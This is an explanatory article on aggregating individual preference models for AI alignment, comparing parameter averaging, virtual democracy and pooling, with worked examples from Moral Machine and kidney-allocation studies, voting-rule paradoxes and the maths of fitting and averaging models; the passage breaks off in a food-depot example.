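# Combining individual preference models into one for AI alignment: averaging parameters or voting

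## Three ways from individual choices to one collective model

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in keeping with human values and intentions. People disagree about values, so a system that serves many of them needs a way to combine their preferences into one guide for its behaviour. Few people can say exactly how much weight they give to each thing they care about, so researchers often ask people which of two options they prefer and use statistics to infer the preferences behind their answers. Combining the preferences of many people is a separate problem, which belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

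The problem arises whenever a group must agree on a rule that a machine will apply repeatedly. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples the allocation of kidneys in exchange programmes, the distribution of donated food and the scoring functions that guide the training of language models. Designers of such systems have three main options. They can fit a model to each person and average the models, let the individual models vote on every decision, or fit a single model to everybody's answers.

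### One dilemma as data

The Moral Machine is a website on which visitors judge what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used it to collect almost 40 million judgments for *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). In one dilemma, the car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians, two men and one woman, who are crossing illegally against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer and move on to the next dilemma.

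A statistical model needs these two outcomes as numbers. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, described each outcome by the group that dies in it, using 23 features. Two of them cover whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they were crossing legally. Another 20 count the victims of each character type on the site, which range from a baby in a stroller to a male athlete, a criminal and a cat. The last is the total number of victims. With one possible numerical code for the first two features, the dilemma becomes two lists:

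| Feature of the group that dies | Stay on course | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers (1) or pedestrians (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Crossing illegally (1), legally (−1), neither (0) | 1 | 0 |
| Elderly men | 2 | 0 |
| Elderly women | 1 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 1 |
| Women | 0 | 1 |
| Boys | 0 | 1 |
| Each of the other 15 character types | 0 | 0 |
| Total number of victims | 3 | 3 |

If the visitor clicks on staying on course, the data set gains one ordered pair, with the left-hand list as the chosen option and the right-hand list as the rejected one. This is a pairwise comparison, one person's choice between two options. It doesn't record the visitor's reasons or how close the decision felt. The visitor also couldn't answer that the car should give neither group priority. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, disputed Awad and colleagues' conclusions on this ground,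 arguing that people appeared to want lives treated unequally because they were forced to choose between two groups. They supported this argument with studies in a different format.

A single comparison also leaves most of a person's preferences unknown. Three people die either way in this dilemma, so the answer doesn't show how much the visitor cares about the number of deaths. To cover more preferences, the site includes 13 dilemmas in a full session. Awad and colleagues drew two from each of six themes (species, social value, gender, age, fitness and number of lives) and generated the last one at random.

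### Scores and noise

In what follows, a voter is a person whose preferences a designer models, whether or not anyone holds a vote. The simplest model of a voter is a list of weights, one per feature, which is the voter's preference vector, written β. To score an option x, the designer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

where d is the number of features. This sum is a linear score, and the model ranks options from the highest score to the lowest.

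A hypothetical voter has weights of −0.4 for each elderly victim, −0.6 for each other adult, −0.9 for a boy, +0.3 if the victims were crossing illegally, and zero for everything else. Most of the weights are negative because the features describe people who die. Staying on course scores 3 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.9, and swerving scores −0.6 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −2.1, so staying on course scores higher by 1.2.

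Real people do not follow such a formula exactly. They misread a picture, change their minds or answer a close case differently on different days. A random utility model allows for this by adding random noise to each fixed score, and it assumes the voter picks the option with the higher total. The chance that the voter chooses x over z then depends on how far x leads in score and on the shape of the noise, for which there are two standard choices.

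In the Thurstone–Mosteller model the noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Noothigattu and colleagues gave each option independent noise with variance ½, so that the difference between two noise terms has variance 1. The probability that the voter chooses x over z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below t. For the voter above, Φ(1.2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that he or she would choose staying on course 88 times in 100.

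The Bradley–Terry model replaces Φ by the logistic function:

P(x over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(x − z)))

This formula follows from noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, at unit scale. With more than two options, the same noise gives the Plackett–Luce model, which assigns a probability to every possible ranking. For a lead of 1.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 0.77 rather than 0.88, mostly because Gumbel noise at unit scale is more spread out than the normal noise above. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same answers would compensate with larger weights. Multiplying every weight by 1.7 raises the probability to 0.88.

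Both formulas use only the difference x − z, so anything the two options share cancels out. In both, the direction of the preference vector determines how the voter ranks the options, and its length determines how predictably the voter's answers follow that ranking. For example, doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the Thurstone–Mosteller probability in the example from 88 to 99 per cent.

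### The three routes

The idea of having such models vote goes back to two short position papers. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, asked whether a group of people and machines making decisions together could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" member. They looked to voting theory for part of the answer and warned that combining preferences alone may lead to outcomes that break ethical principles or safety constraints. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, then proposed, as one possibility, "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives". They also mentioned using only the values that everybody shares, or adopting those of one person or group.

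They argued that combining many people's views would cancel out each person's odd moral mistakes, so the result might be morally better than any single contributor. That is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but combining views would not remove an error that most people share or resolve a disagreement in which nobody is mistaken.

Later work has followed three procedures:

1. Parameter averaging. Fit a preference vector to each voter's comparisons. Take the mean of all the vectors. At each decision, score the options with the mean vector and choose the one with the highest score.
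2. Virtual democracy. Fit a preference vector to each voter's comparisons, and keep them all. At each decision, use every vector to rank the options at hand, and combine the rankings by a voting rule.
3. Pooling. Put everybody's comparisons into one data set. Fit one model to the whole set, as if a single person had given all the answers, and use its scores at each decision.

With N voters, parameter averaging gives the collective vector (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N)/N, where each β now stands for one voter's whole list of weights. The resulting model is called the summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues used this method, although their paper's title refers to voting. Their system applies its voting rule after the averaging, to rankings that the summary model generates. They chose averaging for speed, because a car with failed brakes has only a fraction of a second to choose, which is too little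 time to consult millions of individual models, whereas a computer can calculate the mean in advance.

Averaging uses everything in the fitted vectors, including their lengths, so a voter with large weights moves the mean further than a voter with small ones. But the mean doesn't record how much the voters' weights differ. If half of the voters put a weight of +1 on a feature and the other half put −1 on it, the mean is zero, the same as if no voter cared about the feature, and nobody can tell these two populations apart by inspecting the summary model.

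Virtual democracy preserves the disagreement between individual models until a decision is made. A designer can see, for example, that 55 per cent of the models rank one option first and 45 per cent another, and can apply a rule that takes account of the split. But rankings don't record strength of preference, so a voter who slightly prefers one option to another contributes the same ranking as a voter who strongly prefers it. The method also takes more computation to run, since every decision requires a ranking from every model.

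Pooling needs the least data from each person, so it suits cases where many people have each answered a few questions. It is the standard method in training language models, where the fitted scoring model is called a reward model. But pooling can't distinguish disagreement between people from noise in each person's choices. Suppose 100 people compare options A and B once each, and 60 choose A. A Bradley–Terry fit scores A above B by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. It would give the same result for 100 identical people who each had a 60% chance of choosing A. People who answer more questions also count for more, unless the designer corrects for it.

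Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues criticised pooling for this reason in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). The usual training methods assume that everyone's answers reflect one true scoring function, apart from noise. When the answers come from people with different values, fitting that function already combines their preferences, in a way the researchers consider opaque or flawed.

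Baharav and colleagues order the procedures by how much information about individuals they use. Pooling uses the least, virtual democracy more, and direct combination of the fitted models the most. They treat the last as a best case, because if nobody can combine people's preferences well even with every individual vector, a method that starts with less information should not be expected to succeed. The ordering reflects only the information each procedure starts with. Averaging starts with the most but reduces it to one vector before any decision comes up, while virtual democracy starts with only rankings but has every voter's ranking of the actual options.

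### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

A voting rule takes a set of rankings and returns a winner, or several winners if they tie. With two options, the obvious rule is majority vote, where the option that more voters prefer wins. With three or more options, there are many reasonable rules, and they can pick different winners from the same rankings.

Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it and adds up the points over all voters. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second choice one and the last choice none. Copeland's rule instead compares every pair of options by majority vote and selects the option that wins the most comparisons.

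Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the trouble with 23 voters and three options, A, B and C:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under Borda count, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A, although the fewest voters rank it first. In pairwise contests, A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Each option wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie under Copeland's rule. Such circular majority preferences are called a majority cycle, and they occur here even though every voter's ranking is consistent.

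A single voter can change the result. If one of the four people with the ranking C, A, B swaps A and B, then B beats A by 12 to 11 and wins both of its contests. Copeland's rule then selects B outright, while Borda count ties B and C on 25 points. Other established rules also disagree on the original rankings. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, selects A. Ranked pairs, which breaks a cycle by ignoring its narrowest majority, selects B.

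In virtual democracy, the 23 rankings would come from 23 fitted models. Someone has to choose the voting rule first, and that choice can determine the outcome. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule has defects when there are three or more options. If a rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, follows the voters whenever they all agree on a pair, and orders any two options solely by how the voters rank those two, then it must be a dictatorship, in which the collective ranking follows one particular voter's preferences whatever the others want.

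Most voting rules give up the condition about pairs, which social choice theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half of the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w, from best to worst, and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. Borda count selects x. If u and v become unavailable, it selects y, although neither u nor v was winning and no voter has changed their mind. A machine that faces a different set of options at every decision could run into such reversals often.

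Parameter averaging lies outside Arrow's theorem because it combines numerical weights instead of rankings. The mean vector gives each option one score, so the collective ranking cannot contain a cycle, and the order of two options depends only on the voters' scores for those two. Unlike methods that use only rankings, averaging assumes that a point of score means the same for every voter. Pairwise choices show how consistently each voter answers, but not whether two equally consistent voters care equally about the result.

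## Fitting a model to each person's choices

Parameter averaging and virtual democracy both start from a preference vector for each voter, which a designer has to estimate from the voter's answers. Noothigattu and colleagues did this by maximum likelihood, choosing for each voter the weights that made that voter's answers most probable.

### The likelihood of one voter's answers

Suppose a voter has made n comparisons, and in comparison j chose option X_j over option Z_j. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, a vector β gives this choice the probability Φ(β·(X_j − Z_j)). If the noise in each answer is independent of the noise in the others, the probability of the whole set is the product of these n probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

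L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + … + log Φ(β·(X_n − Z_n))

The fitted vector is the β that maximizes L(β). Each answer adds a term that is close to zero if β gives the chosen option a large lead, and very negative if β puts the rejected option well ahead. For the hypothetical voter with a lead of 1.2 for staying on course, the term is log 0.88 = −0.12 if the voter chose to stay on course, and log 0.12 = −2.16 if the voter chose to swerve.

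The slope of log Φ(t) is φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at t. This slope falls as t rises, so raising a lead that is already large adds little to the likelihood, while correcting a badly wrong prediction adds a lot. The falling slope also makes log Φ concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Each lead β·(X_j − Z_j) is linear in β, so each term is concave in β, and so is their sum, L(β). L(β) therefore has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and a program that keeps moving uphill approaches the highest possible value. This made it practical to fit a separate model to each of more than a million voters. The Bradley–Terry version is also concave, and fitting it amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. If the scores are not linear in the weights, L(β) may not be concave.

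The designer can use the fitted vector to score options the voter never saw. The vector alone doesn't show how many other vectors fit the voter's answers nearly as well.

### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

Noothigattu and colleagues used Moral Machine data containing 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, less than half the number of comparisons that Awad and colleagues later reported. The data provided an average of 14 comparisons per voter, roughly one session on the site, for estimating each voter's 23 weights.

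One of the 23 features, the total number of victims, is the sum of 20 others, so there are in effect only 22 unknowns, and no amount of data can determine all the weights separately. For example, adding 0.1 to the weight of every character type and subtracting 0.1 from the weight of the total leaves every score unchanged. This doesn't affect decisions, which depend only on scores, but it means that nobody can interpret a single weight, such as the one on elderly men, as the voter's concern for that group.

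To find out how many answers a fit needs, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true vectors they knew. They drew 20 vectors with 10 features each, generated noisy comparisons from them and fitted a new vector to each simulated voter. For sets of five options, they then applied Borda count twice, once to rankings generated from the true vectors and once to rankings generated from the fitted ones, and counted how often the winner was the same. They repeated the test with one setting changed at a time:

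| Simulated setting | Same winner, 30 comparisons per voter | Same winner, 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These percentages describe the collective choice. Errors in individual models partly cancel when many voters' models are combined, which is why accuracy is higher with 40 voters. Noothigattu and colleagues expected errors in the Moral Machine models to cancel in the same way. The test is also favourable because the simulated voters follow the same model that the researchers then fit to them. The last row, with 20 features, is closest to the real data, but each simulated voter answered 30 questions, compared with 14 in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that 14 may be too few for truly accurate models of individual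 voters.

### What the length of a vector measures

Even unlimited answers would leave one thing about a voter unknown. Suppose that the voter's true weights are w and that the noise in the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over z is then

Φ(w·(x − z)/σ)

Doubling both w and σ leaves this unchanged for every pair of options, so someone who cares twice as much about everything but whose answers are twice as noisy is indistinguishable from the original voter. The model therefore sets σ to 1 for everyone and estimates the ratio β = w/σ. A long β vector reflects consistent answers, which may come from someone who cares a great deal or from someone who applies a simple rule without much feeling.

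For example, suppose a model has a single feature, and a voter answers 14 comparisons between options that differ by one unit of it. If the voter picks the higher option k times, L(β) is largest where Φ(β) = k/14.

| Times the voter picks the higher option | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| 8 of 14 | 0.18 |
| 10 of 14 | 0.57 |
| 12 of 14 | 1.07 |
| 13 of 14 | 1.47 |
| 14 of 14 | none |

All these voters rank the options the same way and differ only in how consistently they answer. The last voter has no fitted weight because L(β) has no maximum. L(β) is −2.42 at a weight of 1, −0.32 at 2 and −0.0004 at 4, and it keeps rising towards zero but never reaches it.

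The same thing happens with many features. If some vector b scores the chosen option higher in every one of a person's comparisons, then 2b doubles each margin and 10b multiplies it by ten. Scaling up b in this way moves the predicted probability of every choice closer to 1, which raises the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood would reach its upper limit of zero only if every probability were exactly 1, which no finite vector achieves, so the search for a maximum produces longer and longer vectors.

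With 14 answers and 22 effective unknowns, a perfect fit is likely. The designer needs a b that makes b·(X_j − Z_j) positive for all 14 values of j. If the 14 lists of differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others, the designer can choose b to make all 14 products equal to 1, whatever the voter clicked. Even answers chosen by coin toss would then be fitted perfectly. In practice, a voter's dilemmas may overlap enough to rule this out. For instance, no b fits a voter who saves the women in one dilemma and the men in an otherwise identical one.

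The length can grow without limit even without a perfect fit. Suppose a criminal appears in only one of a person's dilemmas. The weight on criminals then affects the model's prediction for that dilemma only, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weight moves in the direction that matches the answer. With 20 character types spread over 14 dilemmas, some types may well appear only once for a given person. Others may not appear at all, in which case the answers contain no information about their weights.

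Software still produces a vector in these cases because it stops after a set number of steps or when the improvement becomes very small. The vector's length then depends on the stopping rule. Designers often keep the length finite by subtracting a penalty, such as λ/2 times the squared length of β, from the likelihood, but the result then depends on λ. For the voter who picked the higher option 14 times out of 14, the fitted weight is about 1.6 with λ = 1, 2.5 with λ = 0.1 and 3.2 with λ = 0.01.

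Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and mention no penalty, so the lengths of many of their 1.3 million vectors probably reflect numerical settings as much as the voters' consistency. This matters for parameter averaging, which gives longer vectors more weight. Virtual democracy avoids this problem because it uses only each vector's direction, but the direction is also uncertain when a person gives few answers. If one vector predicts all 14 answers without ties, so do many vectors that point in somewhat different directions, and these predict different choices in some dilemmas the person never saw.

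### Borrowing from other voters, or asking more

One remedy is to treat the voters as members of a population. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates individuals' values and the shared values of their group together. In a simple version, every voter's vector comes from one normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the weights vary across voters and which of them vary together. Everybody's answers help to estimate μ and Σ. The designer then chooses voter i's vector to maximise

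L_i(β) − ½ (β − μ)·Σ⁻¹(β − μ)

The second term penalises distance from the population's average, so the objective eventually falls as a voter's vector gets longer, and a maximum always exists. If a voter's questions never included a criminal, the model infers their weight on criminals from the rest of the population. A voter who answered hundreds of questions gets a vector close to the one their own answers imply.

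On the Moral Machine data, Kim and colleagues found that this approach could infer individual values from sparse and noisy answers, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that it predicted pairwise comparisons more accurately than separate fits did. But if a person with unusual views has answered only 14 questions, the prior pulls their fitted vector towards the majority's values and makes them look more typical than they are. In virtual democracy, their vote would then depend partly on other people's answers.

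Asking each person more questions avoids that problem. In the food-donation study by Lee and colleagues, many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. The models behind Baharav and colleagues' version of these data have seven features, so a person who answered 100 comparisons gave about 14 answers per weight, compared with 0.6 in the Moral Machine data. Few volunteers on a website would answer that many questions, so the method is better suited to small groups with a stake in the result than to crowds.

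### Whether people give the same answer twice

Asking a person more questions helps only if their preferences last long enough to be worth estimating. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking the same people the same moral questions repeatedly over two weeks. For each question, participants read about two fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependants and time on the waiting list. Participants made 60 comparisons in each of up to ten sessions, six of which recurred in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study with four features and 52 in a second with five.

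They defined a person's stability on a question as the share of occasions on which they gave their more frequent answer. In the second study, average stability was at least 99.0 per cent for the three repeated questions on which almost everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 per cent for the three that divided people. Only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six questions. The measure overstates people's consistency, because even someone who answered by tossing a coin would score above 50 per cent. Someone with a stability of 86 per cent would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24 per cent of the time.

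Haste doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On each divisive question, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. A random utility model predicts this pattern, since a little noise can reverse a close call. Changed answers of this kind are therefore compatible with fixed weights, but they complicate the fit, because close calls carry the most information about a person's trade-offs and also get the least reliable answers.

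Fixed weights would be a wrong assumption if people changed how they decide. To look for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same for simulated participants who followed one strict rule throughout, to see how much disagreement comes from the fitting alone. The results for linear models were as follows:

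| Models compared | Average agreement, first study | Average agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Simulated person with one strict rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |

So even a perfectly consistent rule produces models that disagree on about one pair in ten when each model is fitted to a single session. Real people's models disagreed more often, which Boerstler and colleagues took as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. But the comparison can't establish this, because the simulated participants made no random errors. A person with fixed weights who made some random errors would also produce models that disagree more often than the simulated participants' models.

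It is more surprising that people agreed with themselves only about five percentage points more than with others. The method may partly explain this, because the models for comparing different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models for comparing a person with themselves used one session each and so contained more error. Even so, some of the apparent disagreement between voters in any such data set is probably error in the fitted models, which a designer could mistake for a real conflict of values.

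A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of drift. Its 404 participants each completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney comparisons, with eight features per patient. Depending on the question, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Random error that is independent from day to day can't produce this pattern, because it would lower agreement just as much after one day as after ten.

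Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. Individual models built on a neural network version of Bradley–Terry had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people in the unstable half on both measures than for people in the stable half on both. For comparison, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on a pool of half of everyone's answers. The pooled model made more errors than the individual ones in every group, but pooling alone may not explain the difference because GPT-2 is also a different type of model.

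How a designer should handle changing answers depends on why they change. The steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, in which case their early answers are the better guide. But they may equally have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the right explanation for a given person can't be determined from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

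Their data also show why consistency is a poor measure of how strongly people feel. People gave less stable answers when their models spread importance over many features, and somewhat less stable answers when they took longer to respond. A participant who carefully weighs eight considerations may therefore end up with a shorter vector than one who looks only at life expectancy. Both studies are limited evidence about real policy because their participants were lay people who judged hypothetical patients over days rather than years.

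### Priorities that single comparisons miss

The studies of repeated questions do not settle whether one vector is the right way to describe a person. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that it often is not. In their account, a person judges a decision rule by several priorities, such as saving the most lives, protecting family members and spreading harm fairly between groups. Each priority has its own weight and its own ranking of the possible rules. Difficulties arise because each question concerns a single case and requires a definite answer.

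When a voter cares about fairness across dilemmas, the best answer to one dilemma can depend on how the car decides the others. Suppose there are ten equally common dilemmas, and a voter wants pedestrians to die in half of them and passengers in the other half. If the car sacrifices the pedestrians in three of the other nine, sacrificing them in the tenth brings the total to four, which is closer to the target of five. If it already sacrifices them in six, sparing them is better. The question about the tenth dilemma doesn't include this information, so suppose the voter gives equal weight to every possible way of deciding the other nine. If unfairness is measured by squared distance from the target, both options are then equally unfair on average, and the wish for an even split has no effect on the answer.

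Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They prove that a designer can't detect the most strongly inseparable ones from comparisons of single cases, even knowing that people may hold them. Other inseparable priorities do affect the answers, but a standard fit models that effect incorrectly and can produce a rule the person would rate poorly. Collecting 100 answers instead of 14 doesn't solve either problem.

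Their second objection applies even when every priority concerns single cases. Suppose a person's priorities give evidence of 0.50 for one option and 0.48 for the other, perhaps in a choice between the person's mother and a thousand strangers. In a choice between hitting a plastic bag and hitting an old sandwich, the figures might be 0.02 and 0. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.02 in both choices, so it predicts nearly even odds for both. Flanigan and Si keep the two amounts separate, so they can classify the first choice as conflict, because the evidence is strong on each side, and the second as indifference, because there is hardly any evidence. Under their assumptions, the standard models are exactly the special case in which all priorities are separable and indecision is random noise.

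This is another possible reason for the unstable answers in the kidney studies. People who feel torn but have to choose may pick arbitrarily or rely on whichever feature comes to mind first. The existing data can't distinguish this explanation from ordinary noise, because participants had no way to report that they were undecided. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, forcing undecided people to choose caused large errors in the learned preferences by some measures and modest errors by others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed for an accurate fit. It is not yet known how many people hold inseparable priorities, and Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly, in words, before interpreting their comparisons.

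## Averaging the fitted parameters

Once every voter has a fitted vector, averaging the vectors takes one line of arithmetic. Noothigattu and colleagues used the average as a substitute for a calculation they wanted but could not carry out.

### What the mean vector replaces

A random utility model doesn't assign a voter one ranking. Because of the noise, it gives every possible ranking of the options at hand some probability, and Noothigattu and colleagues read that probability as their confidence that the ranking is the voter's own. Ideally they would average these probabilities over all N voters:

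P*(r) = (P₁(r) + P₂(r) + … + P_N(r))/N

where r is a ranking and P_i(r) is its probability under voter i's model. They call the result the mean profile. It works like a ballot box in which a share P*(r) of the ballots carry the ranking r, and a designer can apply any voting rule to it. Every voter has equal importance, because each voter's probabilities add up to 1.

Thurstone–Mosteller models have no simple formula for the probability of a whole ranking. A computer can estimate the mean profile by repeatedly picking a voter at random and drawing a noisy ranking from that voter's model. Noothigattu and colleagues did this in their tests but considered it too slow for a car's split-second decisions. They wanted a single small model whose rankings would have nearly the same probabilities as in the mean profile. Without a formula, they found no straightforward way to compute the best such model,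 so they matched the voters' scores instead.

The time limit is a weaker objection to a simpler vote, in which each model ranks the options by its fixed scores and ignores the noise. With 1.3 million voters and 23 weights each, scoring an option takes about 30 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a small fraction of a second.

### Matching the average score

Under voter i's model, the noisy score of an option x is normal with mean β_i·x and variance ½. Noothigattu and colleagues took the average of all N voters' noisy scores as their target. If the noise is independent across voters, this average is also normal, with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N), where β̄ is the mean of the voters' vectors. They then looked for a single vector β whose noisy score, with mean β·x and variance ½, is closest to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is zero if two distributions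 are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other.

Their Proposition 5.1 states that β = β̄ minimises this divergence for every option x. The proof is short. The logarithm of the summary model's density at a score t is a constant minus (t − β·x)². Averaging this over the target distribution gives

divergence = (terms without β) + (β̄·x − β·x)²

The squared term is the only one that the designer can influence, and it is zero when β = β̄, whatever x is.

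One vector can do this for all options because the scores are linear. Multiplying out the mean vector gives

β̄·x = (β₁·x + β₂·x + … + β_N·x)/N

so averaging the weights and then scoring an option gives the same number as scoring it with every voter's model and averaging the scores. If a designer wants to rank options by their average score, the summary model does so exactly, and there is no approximation at all. This wouldn't generally hold for a neural network, where the average of two sets of parameters can behave unlike either. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that richer models would need a new way of summarising.

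The proposition doesn't show that the summary model comes close to the mean profile. Its target has a variance of 1/(2N), which is close to zero for 1.3 million voters. That variance doesn't depend on how much the voters disagree, so their disagreement is lost before the search for the closest vector begins.

A designer could choose a target that reflects disagreement among the voters, such as the noisy score of one voter drawn at random, whose variance grows as voters disagree more. The mean vector would still be the closest match, since the proof relies only on the target's mean. But the match could be very poor, because the summary model's variance stays at ½ however much the voters disagree.

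A recent study of organ allocation shows how much a mean can hide. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of hypothetical US heart-allocation policies on six measures. They fitted a linear model to each person and averaged the weights, which add up to 1:

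| Measure | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant rate within one year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

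One measure is whether a patient is biologically disadvantaged, meaning that they have blood type O or antibodies that rule out many donors. The summary model includes only the mean of the weights participants gave this measure, 0.10, but the standard deviation of those weights is larger than the mean. Because no weight can be negative, at least one participant must have given the measure a weight above 0.3, while many others gave it very little.

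Zilberstein and colleagues favour the mean among several possible methods because it maximises total welfare, as measured by the participants' scores, and doesn't magnify errors. If every fitted vector lies within some distance of the true one, the mean of the fitted vectors lies within the same distance of the true mean. In a simulation on past transplant data, a policy optimised for the mean weights achieved 95 per cent of the best value possible with hindsight, compared with 66 per cent for the current US policy. Both percentages are measured with the mean weights, so they don't show how well the policy would suit a participant whose weights are far from the mean.

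### Why voting rules agree about a summary model

For each decision, the summary model gives every ranking of the options a probability, just as a single voter's model does. Noothigattu and colleagues treat these probabilities as the ballots of an electorate and apply a voting rule to them. They use a relation between options that they call swap-dominance to prove that the choice of rule doesn't matter here, even though voting rules often pick different winners from the same ballots.

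One of their examples, converted to 20 voters, has these rankings:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C |
| 7 | B | A | C |
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A swap-dominates B, which means that each ranking with A above B has at least as many voters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. The ranking A, B, C has seven voters, and so does B, A, C. The ranking A, C, B has two, and so does B, C, A. The ranking C, A, B has two, while C, B, A has none.

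Almost any reasonable voting rule respects this relation. A rule is neutral if swapping two options' names on every ballot swaps them in the result. It is monotonic if raising a winning option on some ballots never makes that option lose and never turns a losing option into a winner. Suppose that a neutral and monotonic rule selected B but not A in the example. If the two voters with the ranking C, A, B change it to C, B, A, then B has only moved up, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the new table is the old one with the names A and B swapped, so neutrality requires A to win and B to lose. This contradiction shows that no such rule can select B without also selecting A. The general proof applies the same change to every ranking that is more common than its counterpart.

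In a summary model, an option swap-dominates every option with a lower fixed score. All options have the same noise distribution, so the higher of any two noisy scores is more likely to belong to the option with the higher fixed score. This holds for both Thurstone–Mosteller and Plackett–Luce models.

It follows that if a voting rule is monotonic and neutral and counts all ballots equally, the option with the highest score is among its winners on the summary model's rankings (Theorem 4.1). The theorem covers Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality, which selects the option with the most first places. The winners can tie, as A and B do under plurality in the table, with nine first places each. Instant runoff isn't monotonic, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but it would also select an option with a uniquely highest score, because that option has the most first places in every round.

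The car's computer therefore only has to calculate β̄·x for each option and pick the option with the highest value, without generating a ranking or applying a voting rule. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, under Borda count and Copeland's rule, removing options that didn't win leaves the summary model's choice unchanged. This rules out the reversals that Borda count can produce when options become unavailable.

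### Whose rankings the theorem covers

The rankings in Theorem 4.1 come from the summary model, not from the voters' own models. They resemble ballots from a population in which everyone has the same scores and people differ only through random noise. In such a population, the majority always prefers the higher-scoring option in any pair, so majority cycles can't occur. The voting rules agree because averaging has already removed the kind of disagreement among voters that leads the rules to different winners. No summary model could have produced the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues' example, for whom different rules selected A, B and C.

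A made-up case shows the difference. A hundred people are choosing whether to put a food depot in the north, centre or south of a city. Each person's model gives a weight of either 4 or −4 to being in the north, with the south counted as −1, and a weight of 0.1 to being central.

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each of 50 voters | 4 | 0.1 | −4 |
| Score for each of the other 50 | −4 | 0.1 | 4 |
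| Score in the summary model | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

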